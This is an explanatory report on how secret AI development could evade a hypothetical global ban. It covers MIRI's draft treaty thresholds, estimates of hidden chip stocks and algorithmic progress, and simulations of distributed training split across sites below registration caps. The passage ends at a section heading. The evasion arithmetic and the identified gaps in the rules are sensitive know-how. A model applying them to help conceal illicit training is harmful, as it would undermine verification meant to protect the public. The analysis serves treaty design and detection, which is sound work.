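# Secret AI development under a global ban: how it could happen, how it could be detected, and what a semi-capable system could do

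## What would a global ban forbid, and who might break it?

A global ban on advanced AI would be an agreement among states not to build AI systems beyond a set limit, and to stop anyone in their territory from building them. It would aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. No such ban exists. On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to write a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The same month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks records this. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form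 of globalist regulation" of AI.

Detailed drafts of a ban exist, and an obvious objection to all of them is that somebody would cheat. What counts as cheating depends on how developers make and run AI systems, so this section explains that first.

### Training, running and counting

A modern AI model consists of a huge collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Training produces the weights. It starts with random numbers and uses them to make a prediction, such as the next word of a text. It then measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The long first stage, which developers call pre-training, repeats this over an enormous body of text. A shorter stage, post-training, then teaches the model to follow instructions or to do well in a particular field. Nobody writes the model's abilities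 by hand or can say with confidence beforehand what they will be.

Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes in a user's question and produces an answer, while its weights stay fixed. Training and inference both use AI chips, which are processors that do vast numbers of multiplications at the same time. Analysts usually compare stocks of different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second.

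The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, where each operation is a calculation on numbers with a decimal point. Chip speed is measured in operations per second, so a small cluster can reach the same total as a large one if it runs for long enough.

A ban that states hope to verify has to work mainly through chips, which are expensive physical objects made in a handful of factories. Model weights are harder to control because they are a file that anyone with a copy can run, and developers of open-weight models have put that file online for all to download.

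### The rules in MIRI's draft

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a full treaty text with commentary. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to keep registers and coordinate inspections. Most of the treaty's limits are stated as numbers.

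| Activity | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report |
| Training run from 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) | Banned |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model older than the agreement | Banned |
| Up to 16 H100-equivalents in one place | May stay undeclared |
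| More than 16 H100-equivalents (a "covered chip cluster") | Only at declared, monitored sites |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

For a run in the middle band, the developer would provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China, both physically present, would have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. Either government could therefore stop a run of this size anywhere in the coalition. Exceptions are possible, for instance for self-driving cars and medical technology.

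The Strict Threshold is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art when the draft was being written, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so they use training FLOP as a proxy. They set the threshold below the level at which they expected danger, to leave a margin for better training methods, and they let the technical body change it.

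The cap on undeclared chips, set at sixteen H100s, backs up the caps on training. These chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Few individuals own that many, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. A cheat who stayed just within the cap would need about two years to reach the Strict Threshold. Chips count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a task, so three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that finding sites with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult.

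States would have 120 days to find every cluster above the cap and bring it into a declared site, though large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. States would also file a register of locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers, and renew it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until its destruction was certified.

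New chips would enter the system at the factory. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make those processors. They mention China's emerging chip industry as the exception.

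The draft also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose models, training that could take place outside monitored sites, new methods of making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. It does not restrict research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis.

### Why ban research, and leave existing models alone?

Scher and colleagues like the research restrictions least of anything in their draft agreement, but defend them by pointing to how fast training methods have improved. Past progress has cut the FLOP needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP when the agreement starts would take 10^22 a little over four years later, and training at that level doesn't have to be reported. The chip cap would have to shrink at the same pace, from 16 H100-equivalents to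 about five after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would then need to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider perhaps impossible and certainly wrong.

Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A different approach to AI might need few chips from the start, and limits on computing would then do little to contain it.

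Existing models face looser rules for several reasons. A strong practical reason is that developers have published the weights of many models, and no treaty can recall every copy. A treaty can still block large changes to those models, because such changes take a lot of computing, so there is a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. It is also easier, at least with the methods of 2025, to check whether chips are training a new model than to check whether an old model is doing something dangerous, because training needs much faster connections between chips. Finally, the right to keep using AI gives hesitant states a reason to join.

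The remaining reason for leaving existing models in use rests on a judgment from August 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought these models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. They accept that controls must also cover inference once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm that way. Models have improved since then, which weakens this reason, and every year without an agreement adds stronger models that these rules would leave in use.

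Leaving chips in service shortens the breakout time, the interval between a decision to break the agreement and possession of a forbidden system. Scher and colleagues think that if states scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still chose to leave chips in service to keep the benefits of present AI, and they rely on inspection to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

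Other proposals differ in what they would ban or who would oversee the ban. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same numerical limits but would give control to a new international agency, whose 15-member council would decide most matters by majority vote. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency has written rules, and make it American policy to seek agreements with other countries. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). A British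 bill also seeks a ban, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

Defining banned AI by its abilities directly addresses what people fear, but inspectors can apply that definition to a model only after it has been trained. Counting chips and operations is crude but more useful for catching a secret project early. Guterres's framework would be milder than any of these texts. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes a plan for shared safety tests, standards and incident reports, with national rules that are compatible but not identical.

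### Who might break it

Scher and colleagues name two main threats: secret projects backed by member states, and countries outside the agreement. They also mention in passing that private citizens might assemble a cluster from loose chips. These three differ in money, territory, access to chips and exposure to inspection, so a method that catches one may miss another.

A **party that cheats** is a state that has signed the ban but secretly continues developing AI. It has a national budget, military sites that foreigners rarely enter, and a lawful stock of chips, some of which it can try to hold back. It also controls the police and officials responsible for finding undeclared chips on its soil, and could tell them not to search thoroughly. But it accepts more scrutiny than anyone else: registers, inspectors at declared sites, protection for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, which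 are visits to suspected sites at 24 hours' notice.

That last safeguard, the challenge inspection, needs the consent of every member of the draft's Executive Council. The initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. A refusal would look bad, and both countries would keep spying on each other, but the two states best placed to cheat could still keep the inspectors out. The sister draft requires only a majority vote.

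A **non-party state** is one that never joined the ban or has left it. It also has a government's money and its own territory, which inspectors have no right to enter. Its main difficulty would be getting chips, because coalition members would refuse by default to sell it AI chips or the machines for making them. It would have only the chips it already owned, could smuggle in or could learn to manufacture. It could still rent computing power from data centres in member states, under monitoring, unless the coalition banned that too. Other governments would have to watch it from outside, using satellites, intercepted communications and other methods that arms-control treaties call national technical means. Scher and colleagues expect few holdouts once the United States and China agree. That is plausible for most countries, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation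 Treaty despite its nearly universal membership.

A **non-state group** could be a company, a criminal gang, a terrorist organisation or a few determined researchers. Its budget may range from personal savings to a corporate treasury, but it has no territory, so it is always subject to some government's police. It can legally buy chips on the open market and stay below the cap. Under the draft, states need only make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales above one H100-equivalent and do not have to register every chip. International inspectors would seldom encounter such a group, and satellite images would reveal little about a room with two servers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a project to develop a new approach to AI that runs on ordinary computers might involve only a few people and hardware that anyone can buy.

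Real cases may mix these types. A government can shelter a private company and deny knowing about it, and a non-party state can buy chips through criminals in a member state.

### The semi-capable system

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it presumes that anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is trying to build it. This presumption is convenient as a legal rule because inspectors don't have to prove intent, but it is doubtful as a description of what violators want. An extortion gang, for example, would have no use for a system that might kill everyone and would be content with one that breaks into hospital networks.

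A semi-capable system is an AI system well short of superintelligence that still gives its holder a dangerous ability in at least one field, such as cyberattack or the design of biological weapons. Whether a system qualifies depends on its uplift, which is how much better people do at the harmful task with the system than with the other means they have, such as search engines, textbooks and hired experts. A model that only repeats what people can find in any library provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Uplift also varies with the user, because help that is useless to a specialist may make a beginner much more capable.

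The ban is not aimed at semi-capable systems. Scher and colleagues list cyberattacks and novel biological weapons among the dangers of AI, but argue that humanity could probably survive them and could not recover from a hostile superintelligence. The limits in their draft agreement follow from that ranking. A group could download a model that predates the agreement, run it on fewer than 16 chips and adapt it with less than 10^22 FLOP of further training without breaking any of the draft's limits on chips and training. If that model is good enough for the crime the group has in mind, the group doesn't need a secret project that could be detected.

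The ban succeeds against superintelligence only if it holds everywhere, because by the draft's reasoning even one breakout by anyone is unacceptable. It could miss some violators and still prevent a lot of damage from semi-capable systems, because that damage depends on how many people have the systems, how skilled those people are and how well their targets can defend themselves.

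## How much computing power would a hidden project need?

A hidden project has to perform the same calculations as an open one, and a simple formula gives the time it needs:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved)

A chip's data sheet lists its peak speed. Training runs fall well short of it because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Engineers call the share of peak speed that a run achieves its utilisation.

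### From chips to days

In an appendix to MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues calculate the times for clusters of different sizes. They assume 50 percent utilisation and arithmetic in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. An H100's usual rating of 990 trillion operations a second is for a 16-bit format. It runs about twice as fast in FP8, so at 50 percent utilisation each chip performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. The last column gives the date by which the authorities plan to have registered every cluster of that size.

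| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The schedule leaves little room for delay. A cluster of 1,000 chips that began a banned run on the first day would finish two days after its registration date. A data centre with 100,000 chips could finish before anyone arrived, though intelligence agencies probably know where such data centres are. The appendix also allows two years for the smallest clusters, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty's 120-day deadline.

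The 16-chip cap is less effective against retraining older models. At the chip speed used in the draft, 16 chips would reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on retraining in 73 days.

### What the missing chips could do

A secret project might well run less smoothly than the draft assumes. If each chip delivers only 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, about 40 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak, 10,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is over 100 times the Strict Threshold and about six times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which the research institute Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same speed, 80 chips would reach the Strict Threshold in a year, and 1,600 would match GPT-4's training run.

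Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows. Owners might hide some chips before the agreement starts, or pool gaming hardware and modify it for AI. The low end looks optimistic because the draft estimates that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Inspectors would have to recover at least nine in ten of those to get down to 10,000.

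Scher thinks the remainder would probably be too small to be a major concern, though he says this is hard to predict. That view is difficult to defend under the draft's own threshold. Even his lowest figure would be enough for more than a hundred forbidden training runs a year, and half a million chips could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 300 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

Two points count in his favour. The first is that his range covers every missing chip in the world, and no single project would hold them all, although a project with a sixth of the lowest figure could still match GPT-4's run in a year. The second and stronger point is that the Strict Threshold has a built-in safety margin. If methods stay as they were in 2025, a run of 10^26 FLOP would probably produce something like the models that the ban leaves in use. That would be a serious breach of the agreement,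 but the result would be a long way from superintelligence.

### How fast the requirement falls

Training methods have improved over time. If they cut the FLOP needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, a run that needs C FLOP today will need C/g^t after t years. The draft uses g = 3. Other researchers have estimated much larger factors, partly because they measure different things.

The threefold figure covers only pre-training. It comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites two similar results alongside this one. The halving time in image recognition was nine months. The cost of using open-weight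 models with a fixed score on a test of difficult science questions fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after the researchers adjusted for better hardware.

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common scale of ability and estimates how much they would have improved at constant training FLOP. This requires first estimating how much extra FLOP increases ability, and the paper bases that estimate on only 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. Depending on the generation, the estimated yearly improvement ranges from none to fiftyfold. A second calculation, which follows only the models with the best methods at each date, gives a yearly improvement of about ninefold.

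The highest estimates are Scher's own. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025, he grouped recent models by their score on an index of ten tests. Within each group, he took the models that set a new low for training FLOP and measured how quickly that low fell. The median across the groups was a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average using his own weights was nearly 60-fold. He calls this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. It includes gains from post-training and from using older models to help train new ones, which the threefold estimate leaves out.

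The method is fragile. Estimates from individual groups ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, and developers may have trained the newer models with these tests in mind. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also score higher by using more computing power when they run, which Scher's count omits. One critic blamed the result on two models with unusually expensive training, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16, though the average fell to 44. The critic withdrew the objection and still distrusted the method, but expected that within a year developers could match a DeepSeek model of September 2025 with about a thirteenth of its training FLOP. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

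The differences become very large over five years. The table takes a model that needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train today, the size of GPT-4's training run, and assumes that research continues at a steady pace. The last column shows how long the training would take on 16 undeclared chips, each running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. Today it would take about a century.

| Yearly factor | What it measures | Total fall after five years | FLOP then needed | Time on 16 chips |
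|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pre-training of language models | 243 times | 8 × 10^22 | 5 months |
| 6 | Ability at constant training FLOP | 7,800 times | 3 × 10^21 | 5 days |
| 16 | Catch-up, median | 1 million times | 2 × 10^19 | 50 minutes |
| 60 | Catch-up, weighted average | 780 million times | 3 × 10^16 | 4 seconds |

The bottom row is a poor forecast, because it extends over five years a rate that Scher measured over about two, and the result is absurd. But even the top row is a problem for the draft. After five years at that rate, the slowest in the table, a cluster that owners need not declare could do in five months what now takes 1,600 chips a full year. At a rate of six times a year, a single H100 could do it in about ten weeks. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year, concludes that control through computing would likely become infeasible if one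 consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

These numbers are very uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay that gives only its author's views, collects the main estimates and finds error ranges that stretch from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Some of the estimates assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make true growth as much as nine times slower than one of the published estimates. The essay's own estimate is about 10 times a year for all training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. That seems a fair summary of the evidence, which makes growth of several times a year likely but doesn't support a more exact figure.

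### Would a hidden project progress as fast?

All these rates come from an industry that was spending more on computing every year. The computation used to train the most demanding models grew about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A hidden project with a fixed stock of chips might not make the same gains.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models of old and new designs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it largely replaced, grew with the size of the run. It needed about 6 times less computing at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from all the improvements they studied is more than 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

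If they are right, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from a few old ones that helped more as training runs grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gain would have been much smaller without growth in FLOP. A ban that limits the size of training runs would then also slow progress in methods. However, the evidence is thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the claim about 10^23 extrapolates the trend across five powers of ten. Epoch AI also points out that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training FLOP, and suspects that better data was the reason.

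Better data would help a hidden project more, because some of it comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 percent of the training computing power. Many suitable teachers would remain in circulation under the ban. But a student learns what its teacher can already do, and distillation alone does not raise the highest ability that can be reached with a given amount of FLOP. Scher's catch-up rates therefore suit a gang that wants its own version of an existing system, but they are probably too high for a government that wants to go beyond existing systems.

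*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the FLOP needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers, while advances at the frontier came mainly from using nearly 5,000 times as much computing power. Some developers needed up to 61 times as many FLOP as others to reach the same ability, partly because of unpublished methods. At a 61-fold disadvantage, a team without the best of these methods would need nearly 100,000 chips to do what a leading firm does with 1,600.

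### Costs beyond the final run

The arithmetic so far covers one successful training run, but companies also pay for experiments, failed attempts and smaller trial models. Final runs are only a minority of research and development spending on computing, according to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A project that worked like an AI company would therefore need more than twice the computing of its final run. If that run took a quarter of the total, matching GPT-4 in a year would take 6,400 chips, still fewer than Scher's lowest guess for the chips that escape. A team could skip many of the experiments by following a published recipe, but not if it needed new methods, although many past discoveries took surprisingly little computing.

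Reinforcement learning requires additional computing power. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the project needs computing power to run the attempts as well as to update the weights. Scher believes that post-training, which includes this stage, took less than a tenth of the pre-training FLOP for most of the models he studied, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. Epoch AI finds too little public data to establish a trend. Reinforcement learning can also reduce the total computing power needed, since the improvement from early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. The draft counts reinforcement learning towards its training limits, so a declared developer could not use it to get around them.

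After training, the project needs computing power to run its model. For a single crime this may cost very little. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of test performance fell 5 to 10 times a year, with about a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. But a government that wanted thousands of copies working day and night on AI research would have to keep a large number of chips busy for as long as the work lasted. It could train the model longer so that each copy needed less computing power, but by one estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a tenfold reduction takes 10 to 100 times more training.

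### Do hidden chips wear out?

Scher expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips fail, but he knows of no good estimate of how long this takes. The draft gives the life of an AI chip as "typically only a few years". That figure may reflect how soon companies replace working chips with better ones more than how long the chips can last. A hidden project that could not buy new chips would have good reason to keep its old ones running.

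Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the project's remaining chips failed each year. A stock of 10,000 would fall to about 3,300 after five years and 1,100 after ten. Without better training methods, those 1,100 chips would need more than a year to match GPT-4's training run. A stock of 500,000 would still have about 54,000 working chips after ten years, more than enough to match that run within a year.

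Progress in training methods would more than make up for these losses. If training became three times as efficient each year, the surviving four-fifths of the chips could do 2.4 times as much useful work as the full stock had done the year before. Two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year for the project's capacity to stay level. Scher's hope that the leftover chips will matter less over time therefore depends mostly on whether the research ban holds.

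## Can training be split among sites too small to register?

A hidden project could try to stay within the 16-chip cap in MIRI's draft by putting 16 H100s in each of many buildings and training one model across all of them over the internet. The draft forbids this, but an inspector at any one building would see only a small set of chips that anyone may own. Whether such a project could succeed depends on how well a model learns when its chips are joined by slow connections, which engineers call distributed training.

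### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Most large runs divide the training text among many groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. At every step, each group works out how to change each weight to reduce its copy's errors. The groups average these changes, apply the average to every copy, and then move on to the next piece of text. The list of changes, called the gradient, has one number for every weight, so each group has to send and receive a list as large as the model at every step, often hundreds of thousands of times in a run.

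Developers also have to divide a model that doesn't fit on one chip, for instance by putting its first layers on one chip and the next layers on another. The chips then have to exchange intermediate results within each training step. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second. A home connection carries hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between servers. Every group of chips also has to wait for the slowest group, so a single broken chip can delay thousands of others.

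Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and needs about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per weight and 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, one exchange takes about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

### How DiLoCo cuts the traffic

A method from Google DeepMind makes the exchanges much rarer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle with four stages:

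1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved and sends that difference to be averaged with the rest.
4. The average becomes one large update to the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site begins again from the result.

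In the DeepSeek-sized example, taking 500 local steps between exchanges would reduce 235,000 exchanges to 470. At eight days each, those would still take ten years. The sites can also shrink the messages by sending only the largest changes, coarsely rounded, and saving the remainder for later rounds. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) made their messages 146 times smaller this way in *Covenant-72B*. With that compression, an exchange would take about 80 minutes, and all 470 would take less than a month. Nobody has tested this combination on a model of that size, and the example ignores the memory each site would need to hold a full copy of the model.

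*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated the link speed needed to train a model with 405 billion weights while keeping its chips computing at least half the time. Ordinary training needed 126.5 gigabits a second. Taking ten local steps between synchronisations lowered this to 19.3, a hundred to 2 and three hundred to 0.7. Even ten steps would bring the required speed below 25 gigabits a second, the threshold above which the draft counts connected chips as one cluster.

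Training this way slows learning because the copies drift apart between exchanges. The effect was small in the original experiments, which used models with at most 400 million weights. Raising the number of local steps between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 worsened perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 2.9 percent. The harm grows with the number of sites but is smaller for larger models. Charles and colleagues found that training with eight copies gave a prediction error 3.9 percent higher than ordinary training for a model with 35 million weights, but only 1.1 percent higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, their largest models did slightly better than with ordinary training.

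Undoing a small rise in error can take a lot of extra computation. Epoch AI estimates from the same experiments that splitting training across eight sites instead of one is like losing a third of the training computation. If the trend continued to 10,000 sites, the project would need six times as many FLOP as a single data centre to get the same result.

### MIRI's simulation of an evader

Robi Rahman of MIRI used these and other published experiments to estimate what a determined cheat could achieve. The evader in Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, has plenty of money, ordinary broadband at 100 megabits a second, no more than 16 H100-equivalents at any site, and about two years. The simulator discounts the operations performed by an efficiency factor, η:

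single-site equivalent = FLOP performed × η

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

Each term is a number between 0 and 1 for one kind of loss:

- η_H covers the long gaps between exchanges, which waste 2 to 10 percent of the computation in these runs.
- η_comp covers the compression of messages, which wastes about 1 percent.
- η_rep covers the averaging of copies that have learned from different text. It wastes between 10 and 85 percent and is usually the largest loss.
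- η_act applies only when several sites hold parts of one copy and have to compress the intermediate results they exchange.

A second discount, χ, applies when a model is too small for the amount of computation used to train it. Each amount of computation has a best balance between model size and amount of training text. Small sites lack the memory for a large model, so the evader has to train a small one on far more text than is efficient. The fourth column below includes this discount and gives the size of a well-balanced run at a single site that would produce an equally good model.

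| Target | Sites | Single-site equivalent (FLOP) | Equivalent well-balanced run (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
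| GPT-5 | 2,880 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The evader can reach the lower targets cheaply, but the losses grow quickly at higher ones. In the GPT-4 row, the two discounts together leave less than a tenth of the computation. The run in the bottom row takes about 75,000 chips and two years, whereas 10,000 chips in one building, at the speed assumed in the previous section, would perform more than 10^26 FLOP in one year. For $3.8 billion, the evader gets a model about as good as one from a well-balanced run of GPT-4's size.

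Rahman nevertheless concludes that distributed training can produce models as capable as current frontier models, but the table doesn't support that. He considers the χ discount too harsh for modest imbalances, because developers often choose smaller models that are cheaper to run. The imbalance in the bottom row is not modest, however, since that model has 51 times the ideal amount of text for its size. He also grants that the largest runs would need more high-quality text than developers have so far collected from the open web.

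The upper rows are more reliable than the lower ones. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. He is confident that distributed training can pass the thresholds in existing and proposed rules, but much less confident about exact figures beyond 10^26 FLOP.

The two-year limit exists because a run that goes on too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. At recent rates of progress, the longest run worth attempting lasts about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under a ban, methods would improve by 50 percent a year and chips by 6 percent, while budgets would grow by 3 percent, which extends the limit to 740 days. A ban would therefore make slow, small projects more worthwhile, although every extra month would also give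 investigators more time to find them.

### The gap in the draft and the memory limit

The first problem Rahman identifies is that the owner of a 16-chip site can deny that it is part of anything larger, and its internet traffic probably wouldn't prove otherwise. Each site could manage with less than 40 megabits a second, while the average American connection uploads at 57, and encryption hides the content. Limiting connections to 10 megabits a second would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But governments could hardly impose such speeds on everyone, and somebody who has spent several hundred thousand dollars on a site can pay for a better connection.

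The second problem is that the draft caps how fast a site can compute but not how much memory it has. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory compared with 1,280. A site with more memory can train a larger model, which reduces the heaviest losses in the simulation.

Rahman therefore proposes that owners also register any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds this limit to the draft's definition of a covered chip cluster. The limit would cut the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from about 250 billion weights to 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50 percent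 more. Ordinary research workstations would stay well below the limit, as would a server with eight H100s, which holds 640 gigabytes.

The memory limit would not affect the first row of the table or the last two, because those sites use 16 H100s each, which together hold exactly 1,280 gigabytes. Two such sites could still pass the Strict Threshold for $1.6 million. The draft already allowed something close to this, since by its own arithmetic a single 16-chip site would pass the threshold in about two years. The limit is useful mainly in the middle of the range, where an evader with dozens or hundreds of sites would otherwise choose chips with plenty of memory.

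### What people have trained over the internet

Real projects are much smaller than the simulated ones. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the biggest models of the time. INTELLECT-1, a typical example, has 10 billion weights and was trained with about 6 × 10^22 FLOP on at most 112 H100s at 14 sites.

Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. Training its 72 billion weights took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by Rahman's count, making it the largest published run to use DiLoCo or a method derived from it. At least 70 participants contributed, about 17 at any one time. They alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging weight changes for 70 seconds. Their chips were therefore computing 94.5 percent of the time, with internet connections that many households could buy. The model did about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta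 had trained in a data centre in 2023 on nearly twice as much text.

0G Labs (2026), which sells blockchain-based computing services, disputes the record, saying it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. Its press release doesn't give the amount of training text or the total FLOP, and a large model trained briefly can take less computation than a small one trained for months.

The Covenant-72B run is evidence that slow connections no longer prevent large-scale training. It is not an example of the breach that Rahman simulates, because it reached only about half the Strict Threshold. Its sites were also too large to escape registration. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which amount to about 18 H100-equivalents with some 1,500 gigabytes of memory, slightly above both limits.

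Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the most demanding models. If both trends continued, runs over the internet would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because organisers would have to gather enough chips. It considers two scattered networks as precedents. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these precedents, Epoch AI infers that the networks of 2025 could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but it expects them to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade.

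That comparison is reassuring only while companies are free to keep advancing the frontier. A ban would hold the legal limit at 10^24 FLOP, and a network as fast as Folding@home at its peak would exceed that in five days.

### One owner or many volunteers

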